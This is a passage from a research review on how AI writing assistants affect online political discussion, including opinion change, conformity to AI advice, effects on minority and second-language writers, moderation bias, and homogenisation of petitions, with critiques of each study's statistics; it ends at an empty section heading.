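Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) came nearest to a direct test in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*. In October 2022 they recruited 1,574 people in the United States and paired each with someone who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In a randomly chosen set of conversations, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3. At every other turn, the assistant held back that person's message and offered three rewrites. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view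 was legitimate ("I can see you care a lot about this issue"), and one was simply more polite. The writer could send a rewrite, edit it or keep the original.

The paper reports that people accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggestions, or about two thirds. Elsewhere it reports 899 replaced messages, exactly half of 1,798, so the acceptance rate is uncertain.

People whose partners used the assistant rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. They also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", a willingness to let political opponents hold and argue for their views. That difference rose to about 6 points in conversations long enough for four rounds of suggestions. The people who used the assistant did not rate the conversation any better, but their reciprocity rose by about as much as their partners' did, so the advice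 seems to have changed how they regarded their opponents too.

Opinions about gun laws moved slightly in all the conversations, and Argyle and colleagues found no evidence that they moved further when one person had the assistant. A small effect could still have escaped them. If half the conversations included the assistant, about 393 people used it and 787 chatted without it. The smallest difference that groups of this size have an 80% chance of revealing is

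2.8 × √(1/393 + 1/787) = 0.17 standard deviations

The test would probably have detected an effect as large as the shift of about 0.2 that biased autocomplete produced in the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, but it could easily have missed one half that size. In practice it was somewhat weaker than this, because only 44% of participants were in conversations that ran to full length. The question about gun laws used to match people also had only three possible answers, so it would miss small shifts.

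The researchers found that the rewrites stayed on the same topics as the original messages. But messages for and against background checks have the same topic, so this does not show that the rewrites kept the same opinion. The accepted rewrites contained more hedges and more expressions of agreement than the originals. Some writers may have expressed their opinion less firmly while holding it as firmly as before.

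When the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no sign that the gains in conversation quality and reciprocity had lasted.

### Readers of constructive comments

A constructive comment might also change the minds of the people who read it. For *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) asked about 3,300 people in the United States and Britain to write a post about a political issue that mattered to them. GPT-4 then wrote an opposing reply to each post, and the reply appeared to come from another user. The researchers randomly varied whether the reply was respectful or sarcastic, whether it offered evidence or only emotion, whether it was open to compromise, and whether it mentioned a political party.

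Participants wrote back, and human coders judged their answers. An answer counted as high-quality if it gave a clear reason or offered to compromise, and contained no disrespect or partisan attack. A respectful tone in the message they received raised the share of high-quality answers by nine percentage points, evidence by six and openness to compromise by five. In a statistical model, combining all the favourable features, including not mentioning a party, raised the share from 24% to 47%. Among the roughly 300 people who saw either the best or the worst combination, the observed shares were 47% and 29%.

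Evidence and respect also made people more willing to say that there are valid reasons to disagree with them. But none of the features changed how strongly people held their position or how certain they were of it. To make small changes visible, the researchers had GPT-4 restate each person's position in absolute terms, such as "must" or "in all circumstances", so that someone who had softened only a little could disagree with the restatement.

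The experiment found that constructive counterarguments were no more persuasive than hostile ones, but it cannot show how persuasive counterarguments are in general because every participant read one. Participants also wrote their own replies without advice from a model. Even so, people who received an offer to compromise were more likely to make one in return, which shows how a thread can come to look more moderate without anyone changing their mind.

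### Prompts for humility and curiosity

Two experiments from 2026 tried to encourage better discussion habits. For *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a mock version of Reddit where 355 Americans argued with bots about abortion, climate change or immigration. For about half of them, GPT-4.1 checked each comment for intellectual humility, which means recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. If a comment wasn't humble, the software held it back and suggested improvements. The writer could then revise the comment or post it unchanged.

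The researchers had comments scored as arrogant (−1), neutral (0) or humble (1). Feedback raised people's average score by about 0.25, equivalent to one comment in four moving up a step. GPT-4.1 chose which comments needed feedback, wrote the feedback and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from the model giving high scores to its own wording. Participants' descriptions of their own humility did not change. The researchers asked participants for their stance on the issue only before the task, so the study can't show whether the advice changed their opinions.

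Their definition of humility also covers how firmly people express a view. Phrases such as "I think" can make a comment count as humble, while "strong, definitive language" that ignores other perspectives counts as arrogant. Human annotators found the second category hard to apply, and before they settled their differences, their agreement on it was only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A tool using this definition could suggest that people with strong convictions sound less sure of them.

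In *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?*, Neubrander, Reiter-Haas and colleagues (2026) changed the platform and gave no advice on drafts. They had 2,282 American adults discuss energy and climate for 15 minutes on an app populated by bots. Some saw instructions to "spark curiosity". Others saw the same instructions plus a box with the question "What are you curious about?" and a "Thought-provoking" button in place of "Like".

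The share of posts with a question mark rose from 52% on the ordinary version to 75% with the instructions and 79% with all the changes. Posts also became slightly less toxic, though their scores were already low. Replies to other people's posts hardly changed, with about 10% containing a question mark in every group, but people wrote fewer of them. Self-reported humility again stayed the same.

These self-reports are weak evidence about people's opinions on abortion or the climate. Neubrander and colleagues asked people how well statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong" described them. Someone could become less sure about a carbon tax in 15 minutes without changing how they describe their character in general.

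Asking people to think about the other side may do more than asking them to be polite. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, some of the 1,173 participants spent seven minutes with a neutral chatbot before discussing a policy in groups of three. The chatbot asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video. Participants who used the chatbot changed their opinions after the reflection, whereas the others changed theirs after the discussion. A few balanced questions from a chatbot can therefore affect when people reconsider. If participants had last been surveyed just before the discussion, the chatbot might have seemed to cause changes that the others made later without it.

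### Why biased autocomplete can still change minds

Williams-Ceci and colleagues found in experiments that biased autocomplete shifted attitudes even on familiar subjects such as the death penalty. This is compatible with the result on gun laws because the two kinds of assistant do different things.

Biased autocomplete supplies arguments, whereas the assistant in the gun experiment mostly changed how people addressed each other. Someone who replaces "you people only care about your guns" with "I can see you care a lot about this issue" gets no new reason to change their mind about background checks. When a chatbot does supply reasons, the effect can be large, as in the openly persuasive conversations that Velez and colleagues tested.

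The suggestions also arrive at different times. Autocomplete appears when a writer pauses mid-sentence, and some of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed dropped their own thought to read it. The politeness and humility assistants made suggestions only after the writer had finished a message and so had already decided what to say.

Biased autocomplete also differs in that it pushes everyone toward the same side, so it changes the average opinion. If balanced advice moved an opponent and a supporter one point each toward the middle of a scale, the average would stay the same, as it does when a model softens posts on both sides equally. An experiment that reported only the average would miss this movement. This matters for constructive comments because the model often recommends a middle ground.

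All three explanations are plausible, but these experiments also differed in their subjects, models and survey questions. To find out which difference matters, researchers would have to vary the content, timing and slant of suggestions in one experiment.

A tool for constructive comments can resemble either kind of assistant. If a writer asks only for politeness, the tool works much like the assistant in the gun-law experiment. If the writer asks for a middle ground, it may add points the writer had not considered. A rewrite can also change a comment's stance when nobody asked for that. The gun-law result is therefore reassuring about requests for politeness, but less so about requests for a middle ground.

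### Going along with a machine

People could go along with advice even if it doesn't persuade them. Psychologists have studied this kind of conformity since the 1950s, when Solomon Asch found that many people comparing the lengths of lines would give an obviously wrong answer after hearing a group give it.

*Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) used a similar approach to study algorithmic conformity. In four studies, 1,445 crowd workers sorted simple images while an AI recommended wrong answers. People could do the task perfectly without help, yet a substantial share followed the wrong advice. An earlier version, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, covers three studies with 1,085 workers, who followed wrong recommendations in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (2020), by the same researchers, reported that wrong advice was highly persuasive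 when labelled as coming from an AI, even compared with advice labelled as coming from a crowd.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes two reasons for conforming. In informational conformity, people assume that others are more likely to be right. In normative conformity, they go along to gain acceptance or avoid the social cost of disagreeing. Liel and Zalmanson found that discomfort at disagreeing with an AI accounted for part of people's conformity to it. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that people conform, because the researchers measured discomfort rather than assigning it at random. They suggest that the pressure comes from the authority that workplaces and other institutions give to algorithms. People conformed less when they thought their decisions had serious real-life consequences.

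The image task has a right answer, so researchers can tell when someone goes against what they could see for themselves. People might defer more when judging whether a comment is constructive, because that question has no such answer. *More Isn't Always Better* cites earlier research in which people were less likely to conform to robots than to humans on simple visual tasks, but informational conformity to robots was stronger on uncertain tasks, such as judging emotions. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), which is about moral decisions, cites research suggesting that people defer to AI because they believe computers are objective. Someone who believes this could take a model's version of their comment as a correction of their bias.

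### The participant who feared being "too biased"

*Compliance* means going along outwardly while keeping one's own view, and *conversion* means coming to hold the new view. The Muslim participant who accepted GPT-4's "neutral" reply for fear of being "too biased to meet the appropriate criteria" reported only compliance, but this one person's account can be interpreted in several ways.

The "criteria" may have been those set by the researchers. Researchers usually approve crowd workers' submissions before paying them, so the participant may have wanted to make sure their work was acceptable. A commenter on an ordinary site has no payment to lose, but may worry about a moderator or a ranking system.

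The participant may also have considered GPT-4 a better judge of neutrality than a Muslim whose religion was under attack. If so, the participant's views could have changed after all, about what makes a good comment. The participant could believe just as firmly that the thread was unfair to Muslims, while accepting that a Muslim's defence of Islam doesn't count as constructive. A survey about Islam would not detect this change, but the change could keep the participant from commenting in later threads, even on sites with no writing assistant.

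Accepting a model's suggestion does not show that a person's view has changed, because the model may only have found better words for what they already thought. Röttger and colleagues asked British adults to write a paragraph of political opinion and then edit an AI version until it reflected their view. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI version, and in just over half of those they said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph. Asking them to rate their agreement with the political statement again would help to show whether reading the AI version had changed their view.

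### An experiment to separate compliance from conversion

Researchers could first ask people their opinions on several issues, including some on which a minority disagrees with the rest. A few weeks later, everyone would write a comment on one of the issues. One randomly chosen group would write alone, another would get advice on politeness, and a third would get advice on finding a middle ground.

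After another week, everyone would write two more comments on the same issue without help. The researchers would tell them that a model will score one comment for constructiveness and that nobody will score the other, and would randomize which comes first. Participants would then answer an anonymous survey that includes the original question among many others. The table shows what to expect from people who had received middle-ground advice, compared with those who wrote alone.

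| A week after the advice | Compliance | New standard for comments | Conversion on the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment that a model will score | Milder | Milder | Milder |
| Comment that nobody will score | No change | Milder | Milder |
| Opinion in the anonymous survey | No change | No change | Closer to the middle |

The researchers should report movement toward the middle as well as the average position. They would need the group that wrote alone for comparison, because extreme answers tend to become milder anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, each would need

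n = 2 × (2.8 / 0.1)² = 1,568

people. Knowing their earlier opinions could cut this by about half, to 800, if those opinions have a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones.

Conversion alone would not show algorithmic conformity, since a good argument for a compromise may simply persuade people. To test whether the machine's authority matters, the researchers could give everyone in the middle-ground group the same kind of advice from the same model, but tell a random half that it came from a human moderator. If those who believed the advice came from an AI moved further than the others, the argument alone could not explain the difference.

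## Effects on writers from minority and marginalised groups

Most results so far are averages across all participants in an experiment, which can hide whether a tool suits some people better than others. Fluent English suggestions may be most helpful to people who write English as a second language, but may also make them sound more American. Tone warnings may appear more often for people writing about racism than for people writing about a holiday.

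### Writing in a second language

In Shahid and colleagues' study of constructive comments, Indian users of the rewriting tool were more satisfied with their comments than American users (an average of 4.41 versus 3.68 on a five-point scale) and felt more strongly that the comments were their own (4.33 versus 3.49). The researchers suggest that the tool is particularly useful to people who are less confident in English, which is not the first language of most Indians.

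The study did not measure participants' English proficiency, though, and it reports these ratings by country only for people who had the tool. If Indian participants tend to give higher ratings in general, the same gap would appear without the tool. Still, the ratings give no sign that the tool made Indian writers feel that someone else had written their comments.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. All the participants had always lived in their own country. Randomly chosen participants, 36 in India and 29 in the United States, had autocomplete from GPT-4o, which suggested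 up to ten words whenever they paused.

The suggestions cut the average time per text from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians (35%) and from 232 to 161 seconds for Americans (30%). The two reductions did not differ significantly. Indians with suggestions also finished sooner, on average, than Americans without them.

Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because Indians accepted more suggestions to get a similar saving (25% of those they saw in a typical text, compared with 19% for Americans). The researchers divided each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions that person accepted, and Americans scored higher. But this measure gives higher scores to people who accept fewer suggestions. Someone who writes 0.3 words a second and accepts one suggestion scores 0.3, while someone who writes 0.4 words a second and accepts four scores 0.1, even if the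 suggestions helped the second writer far more.

The researchers also report that Indians had to change suggestions more often, in 63.5% of texts compared with 59.4%. To test this gap, they drew 100 random samples from their data and treated the 100 results as separate observations. That makes the gap look much more certain than it is, because anyone can draw more samples without collecting more data. The results varied by 4.2 points for Indians and 4.8 for Americans, so a fairer test is

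4.1 / √(4.2² + 4.8²) = 0.6

The usual threshold for significance is about 2. The experiment therefore shows that suggestions saved Indians about as much time as Americans, and gives little evidence that Indians had to work harder to save that time.

The suggestions did not help mainly by improving grammar. An automatic checker found slightly fewer errors in the texts Indian writers wrote with suggestions, but the difference was not significant.

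Assistance can make a comment harder to read. In the study by Shahid and colleagues, comments by Indian participants scored 8.8 on the SMOG index without the tool and 14.4 with it. By that measure, the assisted comments require over five more years of schooling to follow, which could make them difficult for other people who read English as a second language.

LinkedIn ranks comments lower if they seem AI-written. This will also affect second-language writers more than others if they generally rely more on suggestions. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the assistant supplied 53% of the text in essays by Indian participants and 42% in essays by Americans.

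### Convergence toward American writing

More seriously, Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-4o's suggestions defaulted to American habits even when it was helping Indian participants write, who are not a minority in their own country. When participants began writing about their favourite food, the model always suggested pizza or sushi first, and the first festival it suggested was always Christmas. No Indian participant ended up writing about the first public figure it suggested.

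To measure convergence, the researchers turned each text into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and compared every Indian text with every American text on the same subject. On a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, the average similarity was 0.48 when both groups wrote without suggestions and 0.54 when both had them.

This rise does not show which group's writing changed. The researchers therefore compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who did not, and vice versa. Suggestions brought Indians' writing closer to Americans' unaided writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' writing closer to Indians' unaided writing by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the researchers do not report testing the difference between them. Their tests also treat thousands of pairs as independent, although the pairs reuse the same 472 texts by 118 people.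 The evidence that the groups converged is therefore stronger than the evidence that Indians' writing changed more.

In a second test, a simple classifier distinguished Indian from American texts with 90.6% accuracy when people wrote unaided and 83.5% when they wrote with suggestions. For the email about leave, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, compared with the 55% it would have achieved by always guessing "Indian". The email task did not involve food or festivals, so the suggestions must have affected more than the choice of subject.

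Indians repeated words more than Americans did when writing alone, but this difference disappeared with suggestions. Some Indian writers may have welcomed the more varied vocabulary, so convergence is not always a loss.

The essays about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, show more clearly what can go missing. One participant who wrote alone described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, who wrote with suggestions, mentioned lights, sweets, gifts and "happiness and warmth", which could describe Christmas almost as well. An unaided essay on biryani named the Malabar style of cooking it and the lemon pickle and date chutney served alongside, while an assisted essay praised its "rich flavors and spices".

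Different people wrote these essays, so the second writer might have left out Laxmi anyway. The contrast is also less complete than the researchers suggest. They say the assisted essays lacked details such as firecrackers, but their own example mentions fireworks and diyas, the lamps people light for Diwali.

Indian participants chose similar subjects with and without suggestions. Five of the 36 who had suggestions wrote about Christmas (14%), compared with three of the 24 who did not (12.5%). Sushi appeared in three essays written with suggestions and none written without them. The share who chose an Indian public figure was 44% with suggestions and 54% without, but the groups are too small to show that the suggestions caused the difference.

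GPT-4o did make Indian suggestions once the text had an Indian context. A tool that waited until the writer had named a festival might therefore avoid suggesting Christmas to everyone. It might still produce the generic description of Diwali, since the writers in that example had already named the festival.

### Gender stereotypes in predictive text

Suggestions can also affect how people write about a group, whoever the writers are. Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, had people write short stories on a phone keyboard. Of the 414 participants in the analysis, 74 wrote without suggestions and 340 could choose from up to three suggested next words. For each story, the researchers randomly decided whether the suggestions would follow a stereotype, such as a male president, or go against it.

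The table shows the ratio of stereotypical characters to alternative ones. For example, unaided writers made the president a man 14.7 times as often as a woman. A ratio of 1 would mean both were equally common.

| Character (stereotype) | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Counter-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| President (man) | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Detective's partner (man) | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
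| Doctor (man) | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Person marrying Sherry (man) | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Person marrying Joe (woman) | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |

Stereotypical suggestions made no statistically significant difference in any of these stories. Unaided writers already made so many presidents and doctors male that the suggestions could add few more, and with only 74 unaided writers, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Counter-stereotypical suggestions shifted every story except the one about Joe, but never made the alternative more common than the stereotype.

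One reason is that participants writing the detective story were less likely to accept a word that would make the partner a woman than one that would make the partner a man. A model with balanced suggestions would therefore still help produce unbalanced stories. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a model suggested women for 26.3% of detectives, the share in the United States in 2023, only 17.7% of the detectives in the resulting stories would be women. To reach 26.3%, it would have to suggest women about 52% of the time. These estimates assume that the effect grows linearly between the two extremes the researchers tested.

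Women and men did not differ significantly in how they accepted gendered suggestions. The experiment's suggestions were single words, while the autocomplete assistants that shifted attitudes suggested whole phrases and arguments. Baumler and Daumé cite earlier research in which longer suggestions had more influence.

### Who feels included by an assistant's voice

An assistant's tone might suit some groups better than others even if its content is neutral. In *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication*, Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024) studied 738 people in the United States who wrote an email asking for a promotion. Some wrote alone, and the rest had a GPT-4 assistant that sounded either self-assured or hesitant. The researchers expected the hesitant assistant to make women and gender minorities feel more included, because research on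 Western workplaces describes men's speech as more assertive.

With the hesitant assistant, 63% of women and gender minorities and 65% of men agreed that it "was made for people like me". With the self-assured assistant, the figures were 69% and 68%. Neither the assistant's style nor the writer's gender made a significant difference, and there was no significant interaction between the two.

The assistant's style did affect how much control people felt over the writing process. About 61% of those with the hesitant assistant felt a lot or a great deal of control, compared with about 48% of those with the self-assured one. Again, there was no significant gender difference. People took more of their text from the self-assured assistant (55% on average, compared with 45%), which may partly explain why they felt less control with it.

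In a further analysis that they had not planned, Kadoma and colleagues found that people who felt more included also reported more agency, a combined measure of control and ownership. This link was stronger for women and gender minorities. Among people whose assistant wrote half the email, each extra point of inclusion was associated with about 0.47 extra points of agency for women and gender minorities, and 0.27 for men, on five-point scales. But inclusion may not be the cause, because feeling in control of the email could have led people to say that the assistant suited them.

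### When harmless comments look hostile

Tools that check tone can unintentionally treat groups differently. Developers train toxicity classifiers on comments that people have rated, and each learns which words tend to appear in comments rated as toxic. The classifiers make mistakes when a community uses those words differently from most people in the training data.

Classifiers can mislabel dialect. "She bad" is praise in African American English, but a rater who doesn't speak the dialect might take it as an insult, and a classifier can learn the same mistake. Classifiers can also mislabel reclaimed slurs, because they usually have no information about who is speaking. A gay man may greet a friend with a word that would be abuse from a stranger. Shahid and colleagues cite research on LGBTQ+ forums where people use toxic-looking language to joke and show solidarity.

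Accounts of racism cause a different problem because they often repeat what the abuser said. Someone who writes "He told my daughter to go back to her own country" is reporting hostility, but most of the sentence is the hostile remark. A rewriting tool that made the sentence more polite could remove the evidence of what happened.

A low overall error rate can hide such differences. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments from most users, but 15% of those from a group that writes a tenth of all comments. The overall rate is

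0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6%

That is close to the rate for most users. But a member of the smaller group can expect three warnings over 20 harmless comments, compared with one for other users. Developers can find this gap only if they measure errors for each group separately.

### Posts about encounters with racism

Some Black social media users already keep their experiences of racism private because they fear harassment or disbelief, according to research cited in *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (Rho, 2024). The same research suggests that platforms' moderation and hate speech policies further discourage these conversations.

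Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024) examined real posts from a neighbourhood social media platform in *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including the newest language models of the time, disproportionately flagged posts in which users described being targets of racism, and so did human users. Replacing the algorithms with reports from users would therefore not solve the problem, and algorithms that learn from people's judgements may reproduce it.

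In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who only witnessed this kind of suppression viewed the community and their place in it more negatively. A wrong decision about a post can therefore affect many readers as well as the writer.

The researchers also found that rewording the guidelines made people across the political spectrum less likely to silence such posts. They tested this on people, but language models also follow written instructions, so a developer could tell a model that describing racism is different from committing it, and then check whether it flags fewer of these posts.

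The moderation models in that study are at least two years old, and newer ones may handle accounts of racism better. But they still make related mistakes. Yue and Vance found in 2026 that they flag harmless comments that use "you" repeatedly. People who answer an attack on their own group are likely to address the attacker directly, so this error could affect them more than most. Researchers would need to know who wrote each comment to test this.

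Advice on tone could silence people in a way that is harder to detect than moderation. A platform has a record of the posts its moderators remove, but if a warning persuades someone to abandon a draft, other users never learn that the person had something to say, and a study of published posts will miss it.

### Moderation feedback from minority communities

Classifiers can also miss remarks that hurt a group without using hostile words. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) call such remarks "insensitive speech" and describe a tool they built to recognise them in Bangladesh. They worked with 11 Hindus, from the country's largest religious minority, and 11 Chakma people, from its largest Indigenous ethnic minority. Over about a month, the participants shared posts that they found insensitive but that people from the majority often considered harmless, and explained what was wrong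 with them by drawing on scripture, human rights documents and their own lives. This produced 132 examples with explanations.

Mod-Guide uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages similar to the user's text and adds them to the language model's prompt. GPT-4's response to a draft can therefore draw on what Hindu or Chakma participants wrote about similar remarks. The user can also choose one of five roles for the model, such as a teacher who suggests more inclusive wording or a judge who decides whether to remove the text.

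Two experts, one from each community, compared the tool's feedback on ten posts with feedback from GPT-4 alone. The Hindu expert found most of GPT-4's answers somewhat correct but shallow. For the statement that Hindus should not worship idols, GPT-4's feedback recommended respect for other beliefs but did not cover what idols mean to Hindus. When GPT-4 used the collection, its feedback included the explanation that some Hindus see idol worship as a way to connect with God.

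The expert on Indigenous issues saw a larger difference. In one post, the writer told people who wanted the army to leave the hills, where many Indigenous people live, that they "don't even know" how little they know. Without the collection, GPT-4 flagged nothing in the post as hurtful or insensitive. With it, GPT-4 labelled the post dismissive and suggested inviting people to discuss the army's withdrawal together. But both versions missed a vulgar sexual insult to Indigenous women in another post.

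The comparison favoured Mod-Guide because the test posts came from the collection, so the tool could look up the explanation that participants had written for the post it was judging. To show that it works on new remarks, the researchers would have to test it on posts outside the collection. They would also have to include harmless posts, since a tool that labelled every post insensitive would have done well on these examples.

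The researchers also asked 15 people from majority and minority groups which of the five roles gave the most useful feedback. Choices differed significantly between the Bengali majority and Indigenous people (p = 0.01) but not between religious groups (p = 0.60), though a study this small could easily miss a religious difference. The researchers do not report which role each ethnic group preferred. They also did not ask participants to choose between Mod-Guide and plain GPT-4, so the study does not show whether majority or minority users would prefer the new tool.

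Advice that protects a minority can still change a writer's opinion. In one post, a Muslim user mocked people who were guarding Hindu temples, said that guarding idols had no place in Islam, and offered to help break them. Mod-Guide, acting as a mediator, suggested a new version about understanding and respecting each other's religious practices. This version would remove both the threat and the writer's religious objection to guarding idols. A narrower suggestion could be to delete the offer to break the idols but keep the objection.

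### Less effort to answer hate

A writing tool can help people reply to hostile comments. In the experiment by Shahid and colleagues, people with the rewriting tool took an average of 5.2 minutes to reply to a hostile thread, compared with 6.7 minutes for those without it, a statistically significant difference. Fewer tool users found the task difficult (16%, compared with 31% of people who wrote alone), but that difference was not statistically significant.

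Saving a minute and a half may matter more outside an experiment, where nobody pays people to reply. Shahid and colleagues expect the tool to be most useful to bystanders who disagree with a hateful comment but hesitate to get involved. If more bystanders reply, the people under attack have to do less of the replying themselves. The researchers also think such tools could be useful in encrypted WhatsApp groups, where hateful messages spread easily because moderation is limited.

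The researchers did not report results separately for Muslim or gay participants, so the time saved is an average over people with very different stakes in the argument. The tool might make replying less upsetting for members of the group under attack, but it might also make them doubt their own words, as happened to the Muslim participant who accepted GPT-4's "neutral" version.

A model's help can also introduce a prejudice that the writer doesn't share. Shahid and colleagues asked GPT-4 for comments opposing Islamophobia, and one referred to Islam's "damaging treatment towards women, LGBTQ+ individuals, and non-Muslims". A bystander in a hurry could post this comment to defend Muslims. A toxicity score might well miss the prejudice because the phrase contains no insult. Explanations gathered from Muslims, like those Das and colleagues gathered from Hindus and Chakma people, would be more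 likely to reveal it.

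## Whether assisted posts and petitions become more alike

A discussion can lose a viewpoint without anyone deleting a comment. Suppose ten people in a thread oppose a plan for an unusual reason, and each accepts a suggestion that replaces it with a common one. All ten comments still oppose the plan, but the unusual reason is gone. No single comment would reveal this loss, so researchers look for homogenisation by comparing many people's texts. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) defines homogenisation as reduced diversity across users' texts, which may become more alike in their claims, themes, examples or phrasing.

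### Wording, content and opinion

Texts can be alike in their wording, in their content (the subjects and reasons they cover) or in the opinion they express. Consider three comments on a proposed bus lane:

1. "The bus lane will help local shops because more people will visit."
2. "The bus lane will hurt local shops because fewer people will visit."
3. "Good idea. My son has asthma, and the traffic fumes are terrible."

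The first two have similar wording and content but opposite opinions. The first and third share an opinion and little else. The most common measure, *cosine similarity*, turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and |a| and |b| correct for the size of the numbers in each list. If the numbers are word counts, the first two comments score 0.86 and the first and third score 0.08. By this measure, a thread split evenly between comments like the first two would look more uniform than one in which everyone supported the bus lane for different reasons.

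Embeddings capture meaning better than word counts do, but they also reflect a text's subject, so the first two comments may still have similar embeddings. Researchers also have to record each text's stance to find out whether opinions are disappearing.

Tone can also converge while opinions do not. Readers in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues saw the AI-assisted paragraphs as more alike on 22 of 29 qualities. For example, the writers' apparent confidence varied less (a standard deviation of 20.5 on a 100-point scale, compared with 24.1 without AI). But the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their politics, so their opinions did not appear to become more moderate.

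### Petitions on Change.org

Petitions written after a new tool arrives may differ from earlier ones for other reasons, such as the news or the spread of ChatGPT. To separate these, Corpus and colleagues compared Australia, which got Change.org's drafting tool eleven weeks late, with the United States, Britain and Canada:

effect = change in the three countries − change in Australia

This comparison is valid if, without the tool, petitions in all four countries would have kept changing in parallel, as they had before it was introduced. The main analysis covered 361,635 English-language petitions. The researchers excluded a six-month trial period because they could not tell which users had the tool.

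Access to the tool added about 54 words to the median petition, previously 110 words long. It raised the reading level by 1.5 school grades and made the vocabulary within each petition more varied. Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more common in titles. The average similarity between petitions from the same week and country, measured with embeddings, rose by 0.056 from 0.240, an increase of 23%.

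The mix of causes across 13 broad topics hardly changed, so people seem to have kept campaigning about different things, but in more similar language. These topics are too broad to show whether unusual demands became rarer, because a petition to close a zoo and one to enlarge its cages could fall under the same topic.

Students who rated a sample of 417 petitions found those written after the tool was introduced better written and more persuasive. The average score for writing quality rose from 2.73 to 3.43 out of 5, and the score for persuasiveness rose from 2.46 to 3.12. Yet petitions did not attract more support. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 1.3).

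The share of petitions that reached ten signatures fell by 5.3 percentage points. This fall is statistically significant with standard errors clustered by month (p = 0.001) but not by country (p = 0.074), so it is uncertain. The confidence interval with clustering by country runs from −11.6 to 0.95, so any improvement would probably be small. Ten signatures is also a low threshold for success. The researchers did not measure success by declared victories because only 1.4% of petitions had one, and some of those had no signatures.

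Corpus and colleagues also followed 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who gained access to the tool between their first and second petitions, the share whose petition received a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. But second petitions were generally less likely to receive a comment. The odds fell by 25% among people who gained access, by 17.5% among people who never had the tool and by 34% among people who had it both times. The difference between the 25% and 17.5% declines could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the tool caused the decline.

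The researchers suggest, but did not test, three reasons why better writing did not bring more support. The tool may have improved the style but not the substance, readers may have suspected AI use, or writers may have felt less attached to their petitions and shared them less. The researchers also found no detectable change in the number of people writing petitions, so there is no sign that the tool brought in many people who would otherwise have stayed silent. By early 2026, some visitors to the home page no longer had the option to start a petition without AI.

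### Longer texts can look more alike

Text length may partly explain the rise in similarity. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With one embedding program, average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150, although the comments came from the same people and covered the same subjects.

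*Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) withdraws Liu's earlier finding that conservative comments on two political forums became more alike after ChatGPT arrived, while progressive ones changed much less. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, and the replacements reproduced 81% of the difference between the two camps. Using a better measure, they found that the two camps became more like each other between 2019 and 2022, but that this stopped before ChatGPT's release.

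Liu and Shu list the Change.org study among those exposed to the same problem, that a text's length can affect its similarity score. The comparison with Australia does not remove this problem, because the tool itself made petitions longer. The size of the effect depends on the embedding program. In Liu and Shu's test, one program's scores rose from 0.452 to 0.612 as comments got longer, while another's stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. They did not test the OpenAI program that Corpus and colleagues used. Comparing only petitions of similar length would show how much of the 23% remains. Some convergence in wording is probably real, since the spread of verbs like "implement" in titles does not depend on embeddings.

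Randomised experiments also show convergence. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites one by Padmakumar and He, in which writing with a model made argumentative essays less diverse across people. In another, by Doshi and Hauser, people who saw a story idea from a model wrote stories more similar to each other's. Liu and Shu reanalysed the 293 stories and found the same result with all three embedding programs. However, the assisted stories were 10% to 17% longer, and after adjusting for length, the effect was not quite significant with one program (p = 0.06).

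### Four tools on a test platform

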